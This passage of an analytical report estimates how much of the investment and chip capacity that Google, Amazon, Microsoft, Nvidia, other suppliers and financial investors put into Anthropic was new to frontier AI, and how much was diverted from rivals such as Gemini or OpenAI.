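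Google also spent $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher who had left to start his own company, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. That was more than Google had invested in Anthropic by then. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

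Other researchers complained about chips more than pay. Anna Goldie, who left DeepMind to start a company, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) that Google had offered her more computing power to stay. Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 after concluding that Google was devoting too little compute to post-training, the stage when developers refine a model for particular kinds of work. People who start companies have a reason to make their old employer sound slow, but several of them gave similar accounts.

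By 2026 Google's investment was much larger and its cash less plentiful. Alphabet's free cash flow was $73 billion in 2025, according to La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google, l'action dévisse*. It turned negative for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията*. In the third quarter Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment and had an outflow of $9.1 billion. It borrowed $28.7 billion, raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares and ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*.

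A company selling shares to pay for data centres has to consider what else its money could do. Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B* shows how much outside capital Alphabet sought in June. Yet Alphabet later increased its capital budget for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion and expected to spend considerably more in 2027, even though it had just agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. If that investment had come out of a fixed AI budget, there would probably be some sign of a cut elsewhere.

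More money would also have done little for Gemini in the short run. PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search latency and Google's 180bn bet* reports that Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, described the supply of silicon wafers and memory chips as a limit that spending cannot quickly remove. An extra $10 billion for DeepMind in April 2026 could not have bought many chips that summer.

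### Did DeepMind want Anthropic's chips?

Google can borrow money in a few days, but it orders chips years ahead. Pichai said in October 2026 that the company's current computing power reflected decisions he had made in 2024, according to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*. In October 2025, when most of those decisions were already fixed, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come into use in 2026. Google must have already planned to make many of those chips for somebody.

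Google's AI researchers, its search business and its cloud customers all want TPUs. Pichai spends an hour each week dividing them among projects and teams. The Los Angeles Times article, by a Bloomberg reporter, describes researchers who felt they were losing out to paying customers. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then at DeepMind, wanted to improve Gemini's understanding of images. He concluded that he would never get enough chips for it and left to start a company. Google replied that it gives compute to its top priorities and balances customers' needs against long-term research.

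The accounts by named researchers don't show that Claude took chips from Gemini itself. Shazeer's team lost its allocation to another Google project. Dai also said that Google paused some research for about three months in 2024, but the cause was one of Google's own large training runs, more than a year before the million-chip deal. Projects close to Gemini seem to have kept their chips while more speculative work lost them. Some of that work might have improved later Gemini models, so customers could have slowed Gemini indirectly.

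Pichai said Google's cloud business is "forgoing short-term revenues" to leave enough compute for frontier models, Kantrowitz reports in *Sundar Pichai*. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) adds that Google allocates capacity to DeepMind first, then plans for its other businesses. But Pichai gave no figure for the lost revenue or for DeepMind's share of the chips. He also conceded that his researchers face some limits, which he thought could encourage more efficient ideas, according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*.

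Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had come to the opposite conclusion that August. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had just given up day-to-day management, and several senior Gemini researchers had left. *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026) summarised the analysts' view that the cloud division had beaten Gemini in the competition for compute and that Google had almost no chance of regaining the lead in AI. Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro in June and later cancelled it, which fitted this view.

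The forecast soon looked much too pessimistic. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, and Kantrowitz writes that it beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models on tests of coding, mathematics, science and office work. Thezvi doubted that it matched Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Even if Thezvi was right, Google had trained a model near the frontier while supplying Anthropic with many chips. Pichai had told investors in July that a significant part of Google's compute was going into Gemini 4.

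Google was also short of chips for serving Gemini to users. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google restricted Meta's use of Gemini in June because demand exceeded capacity. Some of Anthropic's TPUs could have served that demand, which would have earned Google money and increased the use of Gemini without necessarily producing a better model.

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, rejects the idea that selling chips to Anthropic simply takes them away from Gemini. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, he said that outside sales pay for research and that larger orders get Google better terms from suppliers. If Google made TPUs only for itself, many would also sit idle at night, when fewer people use its search engine and chatbot. Kurian has a commercial interest in this argument because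 his job is to sell the capacity, and better supplier terms don't help a researcher who needs chips this month. His argument is strongest for chips that Google has not yet ordered. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement was for about 3.5 gigawatts of new TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, which gave Google and its suppliers at least some time to expand production.

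Anthropic used most of its compute for research and development, the same purpose as DeepMind. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, found that less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. A TPU that trains Claude adds to the total compute devoted to frontier models if it would otherwise have answered search queries, but not if it would have trained Gemini.

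### Money and chips, judged separately

The estimates for money refer to the no-Anthropic case. As with Amazon, they are judgements, and any share could easily be wrong by 0.2.

| Money | Amount | *r*, rival developers | *h*, Gemini | *o*, outside frontier AI | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in 2023–2025 | $3 billion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $2.4 billion |
| Paid in 2026 | $30 billion | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | $22.5 billion |

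The share for rivals is low because OpenAI was Google's most dangerous competitor in search, and Google's known stakes in other developers were much smaller. Google joined funding rounds for AI21 Labs in 2023 and Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up, in 2025. Gemini's share is low because Google could already pay for the research it wanted, but it rises a little in 2026, when cash became tighter. On these figures, about $25 billion of the $33 billion was new to frontier AI. If *o* were wrong by 0.2 in the same direction in both rows, the amount would be about $18 billion or $31.5 billion. A budget document showing that Google had cut DeepMind's funding to pay for the Anthropic shares would change the estimate more than anything now public.

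Google might otherwise have used each unit of Anthropic's TPU capacity for Gemini, rented it to another frontier developer, used it for ordinary products and customers, or never built it. Anthropic's use of the capacity adds to frontier compute only in the last two cases.

| TPU capacity for Anthropic | Gemini | Other frontier developers | Other uses | Not built | Added frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
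| About 1 gigawatt, 2026 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 gigawatts |
| 3.5 gigawatts, from 2027 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | About 2.3 gigawatts |

These shares are even less certain than those for money, because Google publishes no breakdown of who uses its chips. Gemini gets a larger share in 2026 because Google could not quickly make more TPUs and its researchers wanted them. DeepMind already had first claim on chips, and Google Cloud had a long queue of other customers, so the share is not larger. From 2027 Google could order chips specifically for Anthropic, so more of the capacity might not have existed without Anthropic. The table covers only Google's own chips. If Google had ordered fewer, Nvidia might have used some of the spare factory capacity to make chips for other developers.

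In the investor-declines case, chips would also have been harder for Anthropic to replace than money. If Google had sold it the TPUs in 2026 but refused to invest, Anthropic could have raised money from others, who were ready to invest at more than twice the valuation at which Google invested in April. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) considered finance unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If Google had instead invested but kept its chips, Anthropic would have had plenty of cash but few places to buy compute. Pichai said that even a customer looking for capacity in 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors that its partners' conflicts of interest could reduce its access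 to compute.

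## Investors who are also suppliers: cloud credits and circular financing

Anthropic warned of its partners' conflicts of interest because a few companies supply it with both capital and computing. Besides Google and Amazon, these include Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends much of the money on the supplier's products. If the money comes back as sales, the supplier has given up less than it invested. Without Anthropic, the supplier might therefore have had less to spend on a rival or its own models than the size of its investment suggests.

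### How an investment comes back as sales

Suppose a cloud provider pays Anthropic $1 billion for new shares. Anthropic spends $800 million of this on the provider's computing and $200 million on staff and other suppliers. The computing costs the provider $480 million to supply, which leaves it a margin of $320 million. These numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Provider's cash | Anthropic's cash |
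|---|---|---|
| Provider buys shares | −$1,000 million | +$1,000 million |
| Anthropic pays its cloud bill | +$800 million | −$800 million |
| Provider pays for chips, buildings and electricity | −$480 million | None |
| Anthropic pays staff and other suppliers | None | −$200 million |
| Total | −$680 million | 0 |

The provider has bought $1 billion of shares for a net $680 million, and it can report $800 million of sales. In general, if it invests *A*, Anthropic spends a share *q* of that with the provider, and the provider keeps a margin *g* on each dollar of sales, the shares cost it

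*A*(1 − *qg*).

Here *q* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.4. The formula assumes that the provider built the capacity for Anthropic. But the provider might have built the same data centre without Anthropic, and then either rented it to someone else or failed to find a tenant. To compare these cases, suppose chips and buildings make up $400 million of the cost, and electricity and upkeep the other $80 million.

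| The data centre without Anthropic | Extra cash the provider would have had | Frontier compute lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never built | $680 million | All of it |
| Built and rented to another customer at the same price | $1,000 million | None if the customer is a frontier developer, otherwise all |
| Built but left empty | $280 million | All of it |

If the provider would have put 40 per cent of any spare cash into frontier AI, a simple count treats $400 million of its $1 billion investment as diverted. But if it would never have built the data centre without Anthropic, it would have had only $680 million to spare, and the diverted amount falls to $272 million. The estimates for Amazon and Google use the simple count, so they probably overstate diversion wherever the capacity Anthropic uses would otherwise have stood empty or not been built. The cloud providers do not publish their margins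 on Anthropic's business, so the size of the error is unknown.

### Credits, commitments, notes and leases

A cloud credit entitles a company to a set amount of computing, priced at the provider's rates. The company receives no cash, so it can't use the credit to pay salaries or rent chips from another provider. At a 40 per cent margin, a $1 billion credit costs the provider $600 million to honour, so an investment announced at $1 billion can be worth much less in cash. Much of Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI reportedly came as cloud credits, whereas Amazon paid Anthropic cash for convertible notes.

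A supplier can tie the cash it invests to its own sales by also requiring the customer to sign a purchase commitment. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) describes terms that required developers to spend a large portion of a partner's investment on that partner's cloud, so *q* in the notation above was high. The staff focused on competition and did not estimate what the cloud providers would otherwise have done with the money.

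| Form | What Anthropic receives | What it owes | What the supplier can lose if Anthropic fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credit | Computing from one provider | Usually shares | The cost of computing already supplied |
| Shares with a purchase commitment | Cash | Future cloud bills | Its stake and the unpaid bills |
| Convertible note | Cash | A debt, until the lender takes shares | Whatever it cannot recover as a creditor |
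| Chip lease | The use of chips | Rent | Any sum it guaranteed to the lenders who paid for the chips |

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October 2026 lists its largest agreements. The commitments in the table come from Downing's summary of the prospectus. The investments are what the suppliers had invested or agreed to invest by November. For Microsoft, the table shows the announced maximum.

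| Supplier | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $33 billion | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | $18 billion | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Up to $6 billion | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |
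| SpaceX | None announced | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Nscale | None announced | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | None announced | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |

Anthropic must pay the minimum amounts it has committed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier seriously breaks the contract. Spending each company's entire investment with that company would cover only 29 per cent of the minimum at Google, 16 per cent at Amazon and 13 per cent at Microsoft. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors, so much of the money that a venture fund or pension fund puts into Anthropic may also end up with the cloud providers.

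The published total of Anthropic's computing commitments rose with almost every filing. At the end of 2025 the company had $54.6 billion of commitments that it could not cancel, according to the confidential draft that Business Standard described on 30 September 2026. Reuters reported from the same draft that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about four-fifths of it payable whether or not it uses the computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

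The October prospectus gave no total for Anthropic's computing commitments, so journalists calculated their own. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, Fortune added $417 billion of signed agreements to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips due in 2028 to 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Downing got $782 billion to $807 billion because he included every deal in the table as well as those chips.

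On 2 November Anthropic filled in the total it had left blank, giving $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts purchase commitments at only about $320 billion of this, which implies that leases made up most of the rest. The total left out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed price. On 10 November Anthropic raised it to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and some payments running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of the increase since September came from new deals, but some probably came from counting long leases that the earlier figures had left out.

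The cloud providers also earn money by selling Claude. A business can buy it through its Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the provider keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales rose from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025, when they totalled about $2.16 billion. Reuters calculated from the September draft that the providers kept about $351 million of that, or 16 cents per dollar.

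The October prospectus put the share at 48 per cent for the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Hindustan Times reports that fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the three clouds had received that entire increase, they would have kept about 35 cents of each dollar of the $7.8 billion, but some of it went to other partners.

The money in these sales comes from customers, so the sales are not circular in themselves. But Anthropic's reported revenue exceeds the cash it receives, because it records the customer's full payment as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has complained to its investors about this method. Anthropic replies that accounting rules call for this method because it sets the price and delivers the service.

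### Microsoft, Nvidia and the private placement

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI ‘circularity’ concerns* (2025) linked the deal to fears of a bubble. Microsoft's investment could cover at most a sixth of Anthropic's promised spending. Nvidia's investment would return to it less directly, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, often before receiving any payment for their use.

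Microsoft continued to work with OpenAI. InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία στην AI* (2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called OpenAI a critical partner and predicted that Microsoft and Anthropic would increasingly be each other's customers. Both new investors had committed to Anthropic's next funding round, according to a person familiar with the deal. Both are listed as Series G investors, so that round's $30 billion probably already includes their money.

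The private placement of non-voting shares a year later brought in more suppliers. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* divides the $26 billion into $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron, and $500 million from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. Google's part came out of its earlier pledge, so the other six companies added $16 billion.

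Nvidia had the most future business to protect, because Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic under contracts worth up to $251 billion in total. Nvidia's two investments total at most $20 billion, or 8 per cent of the contracts' value, although only part of the rent pays for chips.

### Borrowing to lease Google's chips

Anthropic relies on lenders for part of its computing capacity on Google-designed chips (TPUs). In the first of its chip-lease deals, called Big Sky, a separate company borrowed $35 billion to buy TPUs and repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent. Broadcom, which sells the company the chips, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so it would bear most of the loss if the borrower could not pay.

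*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the debt. It describes about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, which would be repaid only after the senior ones. The data centres have separate loans. Hutcheson found that five companies had borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and that Google had offered support in case the operator, Fluidstack, stopped paying rent.

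Broadcom announced another chip-leasing deal, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The two deals total $98 billion, more than two-thirds of what Anthropic had raised from investors by June. None of this is counted as invested capital, because Anthropic is not the borrower. The lenders were mostly institutions that could have bought other bonds, so much of their money was probably new to frontier AI, though some might otherwise have financed another developer's data centre.

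Broadcom has also offered to lend to Anthropic directly. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, published on 1 October and based on the confidential draft, describes a convertible loan that could cover about a third of the rent on a $125.2 billion lease. The public prospectus lists Anthropic's leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion, which is $36 billion more. That difference is close to the debt in Big Sky, so the prospectus total probably includes both leases.

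Anthropic did not expect to use the Broadcom loan before its listing. The loan and the pledges then outstanding from Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion) make up the $77 billion of notes that Anthropic could draw. The loan would be least dependable when Anthropic most needed it, because certain missed payments could make much of the rent due at once and also limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it.

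### Who else would have used the data centres?

A contract with Anthropic can affect whether a new data centre gets built, because a developer with a long lease can borrow more easily than one still looking for a tenant. TeraWulf, for example, has agreed to lease Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky for 20 years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. But when computing is scarce, another tenant might sign soon afterwards if Anthropic did not. Anthropic's lease would then affect who uses the site more than whether it is built.

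The Nscale deal offers some evidence about who else would have taken the capacity. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*, a weak source, reports that Microsoft and Google both discussed taking it before Anthropic did. Microsoft withdrew after reviewing its data centres and power needs, and Google's talks ended after a review of its computing requirements and capital spending. Other frontier developers were interested, but neither Microsoft nor Google wanted the capacity enough to sign, so without Anthropic it might have gone to a smaller customer or been delayed.

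SpaceX had already built its data centres, which belonged to xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot and now part of SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and later rented capacity at Colossus II. SpaceX told investors that it had enough computing for both its own models and Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*, and Musk said that the company did not need all of it. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out capacity there. If some of those chips would otherwise have been idle, renting them to Anthropic increased the computing used for frontier AI without requiring a new data centre.

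Anthropic kept renting more:

| Date and source | Maximum payment to SpaceX |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2026, SpaceX's prospectus | Nearly $45 billion to May 2029, at $1.25 billion a month |
| Late September 2026, Anthropic's confidential draft | $84.5 billion |
| 26 October 2026, Anthropic's public prospectus | $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated the May figure. The payments may not reach the latest maximum, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027. In November, after an unconfirmed report that the contract would end by mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones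 a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk has reason to sound unconcerned about losing a customer, but his comment suggests that by then SpaceX saw other uses for the chips, perhaps including Grok.

SpaceX has not announced any investment in Anthropic, so Anthropic's payments to it are not circular financing, but they give a rival's owner a large income. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that SpaceX attributed 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue to an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic. If SpaceX kept 40 per cent of the $3.1 billion monthly rent after costs and spent half of that on Grok, the payments would lead to $620 million of spending a month at a rival, or about $7.4 billion a year. Both percentages are invented for illustration. SpaceX might instead spend the profit on rockets, and Grok might lose more from giving up the chips than it gained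 from the money.

### Is Anthropic's demand inflated?

Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere, doubts that all this spending reflects real demand. He said that Nvidia invests in SpaceX, SpaceX borrows to buy Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic rents them. Each transaction looks like growth, but some of the money may be the "same dollars doing laps". IT-Online's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial* (2026), which quotes him, also reports a Bank of England warning that circular arrangements could increase losses if AI disappoints.

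Green compares the deals to those that telecommunications suppliers made around 2000, when they lent heavily to customers so they would keep buying equipment. Sales and share prices soared until the customers ran out of money. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, makes a similar comparison to the telecom expansion of 1998 to 2002, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Flags Complex Circular Financing Webs*.

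Broadcom most resembles those suppliers, since it sells chips, guarantees the debt that pays for them and offers its customer a loan. Amazon resembles them less. It has bought shares with money that Anthropic never has to repay, and its remaining $6.2 billion of notes could convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $153 billion at the November sale price. An equipment maker that lent money for interest could lose its whole loan but had no chance of a comparable gain.

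The reply to the critics is that most of Anthropic's recent income came from customers. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2025, revenue was $1.16 billion and the compute bill was $2.33 billion. Because revenue also had to cover staff, investors had to pay more than half of the compute bill. A year later, revenue exceeded the compute bill by more than $4.6 billion, even after subtracting the $2.7 billion increase in partner fees.

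By September 2026 more than 11,900 Anthropic customers were each spending over $100,000 a year, and none accounted for more than 10 per cent of revenue, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The cloud providers that supply Anthropic also buy Claude for their own use, and some other customers may be start-ups spending venture capital. But purchases by suppliers can't easily explain a customer base this broad.

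The critics' case is stronger for the contracts still ahead. Josiah Waters' *Anthropic IPO: The Last Gasp of a Dying AI ‘Gold Rush’* (2026) reports that Anthropic generated $6.57 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $110.74 billion from financing. The $70.7 billion due under them by September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.70 that quarter. If customers don't spend much more, Anthropic will need its investors' money to pay its suppliers.

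People who call Anthropic's growth a bubble should be more inclined than its defenders to think that the company enlarged the industry. If suppliers created demand by financing their own customer, as critics argue, some data centres would not exist without Anthropic, and more of the spending was new to frontier AI. But if demand from businesses was real, other developers would have had a reason to serve it, and they or their suppliers might have built many of the same data centres.

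### What the suppliers would have done with the cash

Nvidia's natural alternative to Anthropic was another large buyer of chips. Nvidia holds nearly $21 billion of SpaceX shares, according to IT-Online, and it helped finance Inflection in 2023. Microsoft could have put more into OpenAI or its own models. TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that TSMC wanted shares in both and would not simply have doubled its investment in OpenAI without Anthropic.

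The estimates below are for the case without Anthropic and are as uncertain as those for Amazon and Google. They include the maximums announced in November 2025 and the private placement, but exclude Google's money.

| Investor | Amount | *r*, rival developers | *h*, its own models | *o*, outside frontier AI | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to $20 billion | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.6 | $12 billion |
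| Microsoft | Up to $6 billion | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | $3.3 billion |
| AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC | $5 billion | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | $4 billion |

On these figures, about $19 billion of the $31 billion was new to frontier AI, or between $13 billion and $25.5 billion if every *o* were off by 0.2 in the same direction. Nvidia's *r* is the highest because Nvidia gains from any developer that buys its chips. It is not higher because the few other developers large enough to matter were already raising very large sums, and Nvidia could have bought back its own shares instead. A record showing that Nvidia cut its offer to OpenAI or SpaceX to make room for Anthropic would raise the estimate of diverted money.

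## Venture and sovereign money, 2025–2026

Most of the private capital Anthropic raised in 2025 and 2026 came from investors with no chips or data centres to sell it. The four rounds from Series E in March 2025 to Series H in May 2026 raised $111.5 billion. Cloud providers' earlier pledges made up $15 billion of that, and Microsoft and Nvidia had promised up to another $15 billion. The remaining $80 billion or so came mainly from venture firms, hedge funds, asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. The $80 billion figure is rough because three memory-chip makers put undisclosed sums into Series H and some of that round's shares probably came from converting old notes.

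None of these financial investors runs a frontier laboratory, so *h* is zero. Their money would have gone either to a rival developer or outside frontier AI.

### What each kind of investor may buy

Professional investors work under a mandate, a set of rules about what they may do with other people's money. The mandate rules out some alternatives to Anthropic and makes others likely.

| Kind of investor | Examples from the four rounds | Main limit | Usual alternative |
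|---|---|---|---|
| Venture firms | Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, Sequoia | A fund of fixed size, meant for private start-ups | Another start-up |
| Hedge funds | Coatue, D1, Appaloosa | Little beyond what their clients accept | Listed shares, bonds, other private companies |
| Mutual-fund managers | Fidelity, T. Rowe Price | Savers can withdraw daily, so American rules cap hard-to-sell assets at 15 per cent of a fund | Listed shares |
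| Pension funds | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Target percentages for each class of asset | Property, bonds, other private companies |
| General sovereign funds | GIC and Temasek of Singapore, Qatar Investment Authority | Broad rules set by the state | Almost anything |
| Specialist sovereign fund | MGX of Abu Dhabi | AI and related technology | Another developer, chips, data centres |

An investor with a narrow mandate would not necessarily have funded another frontier developer in place of Anthropic. A venture firm has to invest in start-ups, but only a handful of them train frontier models. A mutual fund that passed on Anthropic would mostly have bought listed shares from other shareholders, which would not have funded model development.

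Some venture firms also raised money outside their own funds. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) describes how Menlo Ventures, which could not invest enough on its own, collected $750 million from many small investors in 2024 through a special purpose vehicle, a fund that exists to make one investment. Thrive Capital did the same for OpenAI. Without Anthropic, Menlo's vehicle would not have existed and its backers would have kept the money in their usual investments, so most of the $750 million was probably new to frontier AI.

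### Investors who own both companies

In June 2026, Wired analysed PitchBook's records and found that roughly 90 venture firms and other money managers had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up almost 42 per cent of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's, according to NDTV. By September, The Philadelphia Inquirer put the number at at least 95, out of about 230 investors in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic.

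These are counts of investors, not dollars, so a firm that invested $1 million counts the same as one that invested $1 billion. They also include people who bought only secondary shares.

Even a perfect count would not show what the investors would otherwise have done. A fund that holds $500 million each of OpenAI and Anthropic may have set aside $1 billion for frontier developers and split it. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have received the full $1 billion, so Anthropic's share was diverted from OpenAI. Or the fund may allow no more than $500 million in any one company. OpenAI would then have received $500 million either way, and Anthropic's share would have gone to something like a hospital chain, so it was new money for frontier AI. The fund's published holdings would be the same in both cases.

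Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares backing several model developers to buying an index fund, which holds a little of every company on a list. The comparison seems to favour diversion, because an index fund that loses one company spreads the money over the rest. That money stays in frontier AI if the list contains only OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, but nearly all of it leaves if the list contains every promising start-up in the firm's portfolio.

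OpenAI (2026) named 24 financial investors, besides the Japanese technology group SoftBank, in the round it closed on 31 March. Fifteen of them were also on the list that Anthropic (2026) had published for its Series G seven weeks earlier. Eleven of those fifteen, including Sequoia, Fidelity, Coatue and MGX, appeared again when Anthropic announced its Series H at the end of May, making three investments across the two companies in under four months. Investing in one company clearly did not use up what they were willing to spend on the other, though they might have bought more of OpenAI if it had been the only one on offer.

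OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it saw a risk of losing investment to rivals. According to Clark's *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, it asked investors in its $6.6 billion round of October 2024 to stop backing Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and the search company Perplexity. OpenAI may also have worried about investors hearing two competitors' secrets, so the request doesn't prove that it feared for its funding. The request had limited effect, judging by how many investors later owned stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

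Venture firms used to routinely avoid backing competing companies. When Sound Ventures, talent manager Guy Oseary's firm, held a stake in OpenAI and wanted to invest in Anthropic as well in 2023, it asked both companies' chief executives for permission. Oseary soon raised a new fund just for AI. A few firms still back only one of the two companies. Wired listed Khosla Ventures and Thrive as backing only OpenAI, and Menlo and General Catalyst as backing only Anthropic.

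Exclusive investors may be more likely than firms that own both developers to have diverted money from another frontier developer. Without Anthropic, an investor that insists on owning exactly one leading developer would have looked for a different one, while a firm that owns both already has a stake in the obvious substitute.

### Could rivals have taken the money?

OpenAI's March round was $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, but financial institutions supplied little of it. Besides Amazon's $50 billion, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Of the remaining $12 billion or so, more than $3 billion came from individuals who invested through their banks, so institutions and Microsoft together put in at most $9 billion.

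Anthropic raised roughly $65 billion from the same kinds of institutions in Series G and Series H. To raise that money too, OpenAI would have had to sell them about eight times as much stock as it did. This would not have cost OpenAI control, since $65 billion was less than 8 per cent of the company at its March valuation. But the institutions may not have wanted that much OpenAI stock. In May they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, $113 billion more than OpenAI's valuation in March, so many of them evidently preferred Anthropic's shares even at a higher price.

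Anthropic seems to have had more willing buyers than it had planned for. It reportedly set out to raise $2 billion in Series E and ended with $3.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025). Two days before Series G closed at $30 billion, the press was still describing it as a round of more than $20 billion. The evidence for OpenAI is mixed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported a week before the close that the company expected about $10 billion from venture investors, and it got roughly that. OpenAI also turned to individual investors for the first time. It presented this as a way to share the gains more widely, which is sensible before a public listing, but it would have had less reason to do so if institutional demand had been unlimited.

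Investors that Anthropic turned away from an oversubscribed round offer something close to a natural experiment, because they had money ready and could not invest it as planned. If they usually bought OpenAI or xAI shares instead, *r* would be high. No list of these investors is public.

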